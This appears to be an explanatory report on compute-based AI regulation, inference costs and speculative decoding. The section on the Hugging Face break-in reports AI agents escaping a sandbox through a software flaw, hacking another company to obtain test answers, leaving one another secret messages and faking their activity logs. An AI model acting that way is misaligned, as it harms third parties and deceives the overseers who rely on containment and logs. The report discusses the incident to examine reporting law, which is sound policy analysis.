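# Cheaper inference and compute-based AI governance: what training thresholds leave out

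## What does a training threshold measure, and what does it cost to run a model?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Building such a model and using it are separate jobs with separate costs. In training, a developer adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model, called parameters or weights, until it predicts a huge body of text well. In inference, someone runs the finished model to get an answer. Lawmakers who want to single out the most powerful models have mostly looked at training. A training threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law places duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets one at 10^25 operations. Meanwhile, inference keeps getting cheaper, partly through better software for running existing models, which doesn't change the amount of computation used to train them.

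### Counting the computation in a training run

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP here means the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a thousand such chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

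Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. For every token in the training data, each parameter takes part in roughly six operations. Two of them belong to the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction: the chip multiplies an input by the weight and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight so that the prediction improves, takes about four more. Hence the standard estimate:

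training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers developers this formula and a second method based on hardware use, in which they multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their rated speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In one of the annex's examples, the Commission calculates that 370,000 hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming the chips reached half their rated speed.

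Meta published all the numbers needed to check the first formula for its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is also 3.8 × 10^25.

A more recent model is very close to the European threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network, here 49 billion parameters. Compute estimates for such models usually count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) does in its table of training runs. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three per cent short of 10^25. That figure covers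 only pre-training, the long first stage on general text, so the true total, which includes later stages, is higher. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. The formula can place a model within an order of magnitude, but it is not precise enough to show which side of the threshold this one falls on.

### Why regulators count training compute

Training thresholds are appealing partly because they can be applied early. A developer knows the planned size of a model and its training data before training starts, so it can estimate the total compute in advance, and a regulator can ask for precautions while training is still under way. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the authorities even earlier, when they commit resources to pre-training. A model's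 abilities can't be tested at that stage because the model doesn't exist yet.

Training compute is also hard to hide or game. A developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular test without making it much less useful, but Heim and Koessler argue that, for a given design and training method, cutting compute generally makes the model worse. Companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 assumptions, renting the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold that high spares students and small firms.

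Training compute is linked to risk through "scaling laws", the observed regularity that a model's prediction error falls steadily as training compute rises. Lower error tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk, because people can misuse a more capable model for worse things and because more people come to rely on it. Each of these relationships is only approximate, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge when they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

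They therefore defend the threshold as a first filter that picks out a small number of models for closer scrutiny through notification, testing and risk assessment. The results should then decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full study of the ecological risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise gives ease of early identification as the main reason for using the measure. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe thresholds in general as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and add that lawmakers should be able to replace the metric as well as update the number.

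This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that compute is a rough measure, but it works better for harmless models that the filter catches than for dangerous ones that it misses. A harmless model gets some unnecessary testing, after which the regulator can relax, while a dangerous one may never get the closer scrutiny it needs. Heim and Koessler saw part of this problem. They cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggest that regulators might set the threshold about an order of magnitude lower to allow for this. But they wrote in 2024, before the widespread use of reasoning models, which may generate thousands of tokens of working before they answer. A model's capabilities now depend more on how much inference its user can afford.

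### The cost of running a model

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

*LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on how fast models can generate text, counts the operations in Llama 3 layer by layer, again using two operations per weight. For a mixture of experts, the count again includes only the active parameters.

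| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference per token (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^10 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^11 |

Put the two formulas side by side and the parameters cancel. A training run uses as much computation as inference on three times the number of training tokens. For the largest Llama 3 that is about 47 trillion tokens, and once its users have gone past that mark, running the model has taken more arithmetic than making it. (Both formulas leave out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it. That work is small for short texts, but it comes to dominate when a text runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens.)

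However, FLOP are a poor guide to the cost of inference, because arithmetic is often not the limiting factor. A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the last. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that prefill resembles training, with plenty of arithmetic to do in parallel, while decode spends most of its time fetching data from memory.

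During decode, a chip can spend far more time reading a model's weights than doing arithmetic, even when the model is small. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, which fill 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. The chip's arithmetic units cannot hold that much, so the chip must read the weights from its main memory again for every token. NVIDIA lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so each read takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is 16 billion FLOP, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the H100's rated speed for 16-bit numbers. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

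Prefill is limited by arithmetic instead of by the time needed to read the weights. For a 1,000-token prompt, the chip still reads the weights once, in 4.8 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 16 milliseconds. On this chip, the two times are equal when each reading of the weights serves about 300 tokens. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) reaches a similar figure from the H100's specifications, which imply that the chip can perform about 295 FLOP for every byte it fetches, while decoding for a single user needs about one. *FengHuang* (2025) reports a similar contrast in measurements of a real model, with Qwen3 moving roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP in decode as in prefill.

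The obvious remedy is to process requests from many people in one batch. The chip can then load the parameters once and reuse them for every request, as *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) describes. The KV cache limits how large the batch can grow. It stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens of a conversation so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again. Each conversation has its own cache, which the chip must read at every step. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) put the cache for Llama 3 8B at 537 megabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes for one of 128,000, which is more than the model's parameters take up.

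If an H100 serves 100 conversations of 4,000 tokens each, the weights and caches take up about 70 of its 80 gigabytes of memory. One pass through them takes about 21 milliseconds and yields 100 tokens. That is about 0.2 milliseconds per token, compared with almost 5 for a single user. Batching therefore cuts the chip time per token more than twentyfold without changing the FLOP per token. Even so, the arithmetic for the whole batch takes less than 2 of the 21 milliseconds.

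Most of the methods in later sections use this leftover arithmetic capacity. Speculative decoding, for example, uses it to check several guessed tokens during a single reading of the weights. Some guesses are wrong, so the chip does more arithmetic per answer, but it still finishes sooner. The leftover capacity is likely to persist. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening.

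### Serving-side and model-side gains

An AI answer can become cheaper because the same model runs more efficiently or because a different model produces it. A serving-side gain reduces the cost or time of running a given model while leaving its weights essentially unchanged. Batching and speculative decoding are examples. A model-side gain reduces the cost of reaching a given score through training a new or smaller model. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one.

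A model-side gain requires a training run, and a regulator can count that run's compute even if the total is below the training threshold. A serving-side gain requires no new training, so it can arrive years after a model was trained. It applies equally to models that regulators have already examined and to those that were always too small to interest them.

With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the FLOP per token and 10 per cent of the KV cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs. These reductions are model-side gains rather than improvements in serving, because they come largely from a redesigned network and DeepSeek had to train a new model to get them.

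In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz draw a related distinction for the cost of training, between cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Hardware delivered twice as many operations per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. These algorithmic improvements reach users through newly trained models. Heim and Pilz don't cover software that makes an old model cheaper to run.

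Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, can fall on either side of the border between serving-side and model-side gains. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to 4 and cut the reading time from 4.8 milliseconds to 1.2. Patel and Singh describe a method, GPTQ, that compresses a finished model of 175 billion parameters to three or four bits per weight in a few hours of chip time, with minimal loss of accuracy. The weights change slightly, but the model is recognisably the same, so this counts as a serving-side gain. DeepSeek, however, prepared V4 for 4-bit weights during its later training stages, so at least part of that saving belongs on the model side.

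Cheaper chips belong to neither category, but published prices often combine their effect with that of software. NVIDIA, citing April 2026 benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that running the model GPT-OSS-120B costs about $0.09 per million tokens on an H100 and $0.02 on its newer B200. The model is the same, so none of this 4.5-fold difference is a model-side gain. But the two chips ran different serving software, and the B200 delivered 55 tokens per second to each user, compared with 66 on the H100. The difference therefore reflects a better chip, different software and somewhat slower service.

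## What do current laws count, and does any inference enter the total?

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which AI developers have the heaviest duties. Inference can count toward the total when a developer uses it to build or improve a model, but it does not count when a company runs a finished model to answer its users.

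| Law | Threshold | What goes into the count |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and other work to improve the model before deployment |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Closely follow California |

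### The European rule

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

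Under Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes the computation behind any work that a developer does before release to make the model more capable. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines follow the same approach. Reinforcement learning isn't among the examples, but it fits the description because developers use it to make models better at reasoning and coding.

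Two of these activities involve a lot of inference. Synthetic data is training text that a model writes token by token, as it would write for a customer. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely.

Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP less than the European threshold. Generating three trillion tokens of training data, at about 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, would bring the total up to the threshold. If DeepSeek also trained the model on everything it generated, about 760 billion tokens would be enough, because training takes six operations per parameter for each token on top of the two for generating it. But the same model could generate three hundred trillion tokens for paying customers without adding to the legal total.

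Whether inference counts depends on its purpose, which can be hard to determine. Suppose a company answers a customer's question and trains on the conversation a month later. The recital seems to leave out the computation behind the original answer, because the company was serving a customer at the time, but a regulator could argue that the answer became synthetic data once the company decided to train on it. Testing is easier to classify. Measuring a model's capabilities doesn't enhance them, so that computation shouldn't count.

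The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A cloud company that downloads an open model and writes better software for running it uses no training compute, so the rule doesn't affect it, however many people it serves.

### California and the states that followed it

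The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than that many "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislators used the same number and phrase in SB 53, which they passed later that year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than that amount of compute. Anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

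Heavier duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce the risks.

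The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", so the total carries over from one version of a model to the next. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then given another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is a frontier model, even though neither stage reaches 10^26 alone. The statute doesn't specify whether the count includes the operations used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, as well as those used to update its weights. It almost certainly does, since reinforcement learning can't happen without those attempts.

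The Californian and European counts could differ most on synthetic data, because SB 53 doesn't mention it. If a developer uses a large model with 49 billion active parameters to generate a trillion tokens, then trains a small model with 8 billion parameters on them, generating the text takes about 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP and the training takes about 4.8 × 10^22. The European total for the small model would be about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A Californian developer could argue that only the training counts, which would make the total a third as large. Both totals are far below either threshold, but the omission matters because developers commonly use this method to make small models capable.

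New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, as the law firm Shumaker notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Its compute count differs little, however. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act as New York later amended it. A model below California's compute threshold will therefore probably be below the thresholds in New York and Illinois too.

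By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does fairly well on all three, but a running total of inference would do badly because it keeps growing after release and, for an open model, is spread across all the companies that run a copy.

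Leaving ordinary use out of a measure of capability also makes sense, because use doesn't make a model more capable. If a law added serving compute to training compute, the total for the largest Llama 3 model would double once it had served about 47 trillion tokens.

### Could a faster serving method trigger a new duty?

Batching and speculative decoding change how a chip runs a model, but they can't directly change the compute total once training is over, because all four laws exclude that later work. The company running the model may also fall outside the laws. SB 53 places its duties on those who train frontier models, so a company that only hosts someone else's model isn't a frontier developer.

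A faster inference method could still indirectly create a legal duty by changing how a developer trains. Developers can use the same inference software to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Speculative decoding would probably raise the FLOP count of each attempt slightly, because some guesses are wrong, but it would make the attempt quicker and cheaper. A developer that spent the savings on twice as many attempts would roughly double this part of its training compute and might cross a threshold.

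Some serving methods also need a little training. Speculative decoding often relies on a small helper model to guess the next few tokens. Training a helper with one billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.06 per cent of the European threshold. If a regulator added this to the main model's total, it would matter only for a model already just below the threshold.

Cheaper inference could most plausibly affect a model's classification through the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria, which include a model's benchmark scores and its number of registered users. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. If cheaper inference led a developer to cut its prices and its customers multiplied,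 the model could become a candidate for designation with no further training. The developer would have no extra obligations until the Commission decided to designate the model.

SB 53 has no comparable power. Cheaper serving could help a developer's revenue pass $500 million, but that matters only if the developer has already trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Such a developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. New serving software that leaves the weights unchanged would be hard to call a modification of the model. Compressing the weights to four bits is a less clear case because it changes them.

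SB 53 refers loosely to the amount of inference in one requirement. A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to use a frontier model "extensively internally". Lower running costs could make internal use more extensive, but the law doesn't define "extensively" with a number, and the duty applies only to models that have already passed the training threshold.

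### Capable models below the Californian threshold

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, adds that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some used considerably less compute. Leading labs usually keep such figures secret from their competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside for Anthropic, but thought the issue had become too important to stay quiet about.

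The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish further clarified that his figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. If so, it covers roughly what SB 53 counts. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions, and he guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP. He also roughly calculated that if Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and training methods have since become about three times as efficient, a new model of the same ability would need about 10^26 FLOP. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how quickly models of a given capability could fall below a fixed threshold.

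SB 53's duties attach to individual frontier models, so even if Anthropic is a frontier developer because of its largest models, the law doesn't require a transparency report for a Claude model that stayed below 10^26. It encourages developers to report safety incidents involving such models but doesn't require it. The European threshold is ten times lower and may well cover many of these models, though McCandlish's statement doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

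California politicians had anticipated the problem. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also relies on a compute threshold, but the legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed.

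McCandlish says the figures are low because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms rather than more compute. Those gains are mainly in the models themselves. His disclosure is therefore good evidence that a 10^26 threshold misses capable models because training has become more efficient. It doesn't show how much those models cost to run or whether better serving software contributed to their results. Long reasoning during use may account for part of some models' performance, but a training total can't show how much.

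Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. On the day of McCandlish's statement, the company's chief science officer discussed using a different measure, pre-training loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A limit based on that measure alone would leave out even the inference used in reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts.

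### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI switched off the safety filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

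According to IT之家, McCandlish cited the incident as an example of what a regulator misses by relying only on the compute threshold. California officials gave a different explanation. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office's later statement to Mission Local suggests that he was referring to the type of incident, not the amount of compute. A spokesperson said the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

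The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them are unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Arnold and Llerena rule out these three because the Hugging Face break-in caused no injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage.

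The remaining kind doesn't require physical harm. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it out, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Whether the break-in qualifies depends on each of these conditions:

- **Deception.** Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A later investigation by the research organisation METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, as Mission Local reports. That makes deception considerably easier to argue.
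- **The exception for evaluations.** KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The wording is narrower than that. It excludes tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, whereas OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exception.
- **Catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest condition to meet, because an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries is a long way from the mass harm that the statute describes.

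The definition of an incident is therefore enough to explain why OpenAI may have had no duty to report, whatever its models' training compute. One or both models may also have been below 10^26 operations, which would have made reporting voluntary anyway. Outsiders can't check this while developers keep their figures secret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, complained at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would still have left the same four definitions in place. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so their laws have the same gap.

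The break-in is therefore weaker evidence that compute thresholds are too high than the Claude figures are, and it isn't evidence that cheap inference got around the law. Running hundreds of agents at once takes a lot of inference, but the reporting rule doesn't depend on how many agents a developer runs or what they cost.

The break-in did expose a problem with unreleased models. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI later acknowledged an internal research model had played the broadest confirmed role in it. She argues that the European AI Act may apply to such models even if a company never releases them. In California, OpenAI itself has asked for SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

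California's government published its own proposals in November 2026 in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The official announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown or to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

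None of these headline recommendations includes a new compute figure. Wider incident reporting could cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Standards for all AI companies would also apply to developers whose models stay below 10^26 operations, if legislators took the phrase literally. The definition in SB 53 stands until the legislature acts.

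## How do speculative and parallel decoding speed up a model?

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while a chip reads a model's weights from memory. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together in one reading of its weights. When the predictions are good, that reading yields several tokens instead of one.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced speculative decoding at Google in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. About two months later, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind published the same idea, developed independently, in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. Both methods rely on some tokens being much easier to predict than others. A small model can often finish a stock phrase or a standard line of code as well as a large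 one can. In one Google demonstration, a 97-million-parameter model used guesses from a 6-million-parameter model to write a 38-token sentence in nine passes instead of 38.

### Guessing and checking

Although the large model has to write its tokens one at a time, it can check several guesses at once, just as it reads a prompt. One round works like this:

1. The draft model writes a few tokens, say four, one after another. The software records the probability that the draft model gave to each.
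2. The large model reads the text so far and all four guesses in one pass. This produces its own probabilities for the next token at five positions: one for each guess and one for the token after the last guess.
3. The software goes through the guesses from left to right and accepts or rejects each one by comparing the two models' probabilities. At the first rejection, it throws away all the later guesses and draws a replacement for the rejected token.
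4. If all four guesses pass, the software draws a fifth token from the large model's last set of probabilities, which it already has.

Every round therefore produces one to five tokens, and the large model never needs more passes than in ordinary decoding.

The rule in step 3 keeps the output faithful to the large model. Let p(x) be the probability that the large model gives to a token x, and q(x) the probability that the draft model gives to it. The software accepts a guess x with probability

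min(1, p(x)/q(x))

Speculative decoding always keeps the draft model's guess if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model does. Otherwise, it keeps the guess only some of the time. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave too low a probability, each with a probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model give to token x.

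Suppose the next word can only be "tea" or "coffee". The draft model gives "tea" a probability of 70 per cent and "coffee" 30 per cent, while the large model gives each 50 per cent. The draft model guesses "coffee" 30 per cent of the time, and the software always accepts it. It guesses "tea" 70 per cent of the time, and the software accepts five-sevenths of those guesses, so "tea" is chosen 50 per cent of the time overall. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, the software rejects "tea" and chooses "coffee", the only other option. The final split is 50–50, the same as if the large model had chosen alone.

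The general proof takes the same steps. The probability that the draft model guesses x and the software accepts it is

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

The software rejects whatever guess it has with a total probability of 1 − Σ min(p, q), summed over all tokens. Because the large model's probabilities add up to one, this is the same as Σ max(0, p − q). That sum is also the number by which the software divides max(0, p(x) − q(x)) to turn it into a probability for the replacement. The two cancel, so the chance of ending up with x by way of a rejection is max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two routes gives

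min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

A bad draft model therefore wastes time but can't change the distribution of the output. Each possible answer is as likely as before, though two runs may not match word for word. Hardware rounding also introduces tiny differences that can change an answer, but this happens without speculative decoding too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers without speculative decoding varied between 674 and 737 tokens depending only on how many requests the chip was handling. For practical purposes, a safety test of a model run without speculative decoding also applies to the same model run with exact speculative decoding.

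### The speed-up and the extra arithmetic

Three numbers largely determine the gain: the chance a that a guess is accepted, the number of guesses g in each round, and the time c that the draft model takes for one token as a fraction of a large-model pass. If every guess has the same chance of passing, a round yields one token for certain, another with probability a, another with probability a², and so on. The sum is

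expected tokens per pass = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

A round takes one pass of the large model and g passes of the draft model, so

speed-up = expected tokens per pass / (gc + 1)

With an acceptance rate of 0.8, four guesses per pass and a draft model that takes 5 per cent as long as the large one, each pass yields (1 − 0.8^5)/0.2, or about 3.4 tokens on average. The four guesses make each pass take 1.2 times as long, so the overall speed-up is about 2.8.

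Speculative decoding uses more arithmetic, however, because the large model also processes guesses that the software throws away. In this round, it processed five tokens to produce 3.4. If each of the draft model's four tokens takes 5 per cent as much arithmetic as one of the large model's, the round uses 5.2 tokens' worth of arithmetic, or about 1.5 times as much per finished token as ordinary decoding. For Llama 3 8B, the figure would rise from 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token to about 2.5 × 10^10.

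This is a problem for regulating inference by counting FLOP. A company that switched on speculative decoding would appear to be using its model about 50 per cent more, even if it gave the same answers to the same customers. It would generate about a third fewer tokens from a fixed allowance of FLOP, but 2.8 times as many from a fixed allowance of chip time.

The formula agrees fairly well with the first experiments. Leviathan and his co-authors tested T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on one of Google's TPU v4 chips, one request at a time. With a draft model of 77 million parameters, translation from English to German was 3.4 times as fast when the software always chose the most probable token, compared with a predicted 3.2. When the software drew tokens at random in the usual way, the speed-up was 2.6. A draft model ten times larger raised the acceptance rate from 0.75 to 0.82 when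 the software chose the most probable token, but was so much slower that the speed-up fell from 3.4 to 1.7. Even a simple table of which word tends to follow which gave a speed-up of 1.25.

DeepMind's team tested the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model running on 16 TPU v4 chips, again with one request at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter draft model and gave it only eight layers to keep it fast, since layers have to run one after another. With the draft model guessing four tokens per round, the time per token fell from 14.1 milliseconds to 7.5 for news summaries (1.9 times faster) and 5.7 for computer code (2.5 times faster). Code sped up more because it is more predictable. Chinchilla's test scores barely changed.

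### Better ways of guessing

Using a separate draft model means finding or training a small model that uses the same tokens as the large one and predicts similar text. Most later designs take the guesses from the large model itself. By the time it has produced one token, its internal state contains clues about the next few.

*Medusa* (2024) adds several small prediction heads to the top of a finished model. One guesses the token two places ahead, another the token three places ahead, and so on. The software combines their best guesses into a tree of possible continuations and checks the branches together. When handling one request at a time, the open models Vicuna and Zephyr, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, ran 2.3 to 2.8 times as fast with this method.

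Medusa's heads make their guesses independently of one another. The EAGLE series instead adds a small network that guesses one token at a time, basing each guess on the ones before it. The first version predicted the large model's internal state and converted that into tokens. EAGLE-2 varied the shape of the tree of guesses, adding more branches where the draft was confident. In *EAGLE-3*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) dropped the prediction of internal states, took information from several layers of the large model instead of only the last, and trained the draft network on its own earlier guesses, since it has to work from those in use. On Vicuna-13B, always choosing the most probable token, they measured average speed-ups of 1.9× for a separate draft model, 2.1× for Medusa, 3.1× for EAGLE, 4.2× for EAGLE-2 and 5.5× for EAGLE-3.

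Those figures compare each method with ordinary decoding in research software, which isn't a very fast baseline. In that software, EAGLE-3 made Llama 3.1 8B run 4.4 times as fast on a set of chat questions. In SGLang, a program that companies use to serve models, it raised the speed of a single request on one H100 from 158 to 373 tokens per second, a factor of 2.4. Other groups that compared EAGLE-3 with their own methods on the newer Qwen3-8B also found that it roughly doubled the speed.

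DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 to predict the next two tokens at each position instead of one, a technique called multi-token prediction. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the second prediction, which serves as the guess, is accepted 85 to 90 per cent of the time, and the model produces 1.8 times as many tokens per second. With one guess per round and an acceptance rate of 0.85 to 0.9, the formula gives a similar figure of about 1.9 tokens per pass, before accounting for the time spent guessing. It is hard to extend the gain by using the same module to guess further ahead, because DeepSeek trained it to look only one extra token ahead. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model trained with three such prediction layers that share parameters. With four guessing steps, it averaged 2.76 tokens per round, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the same number of steps.

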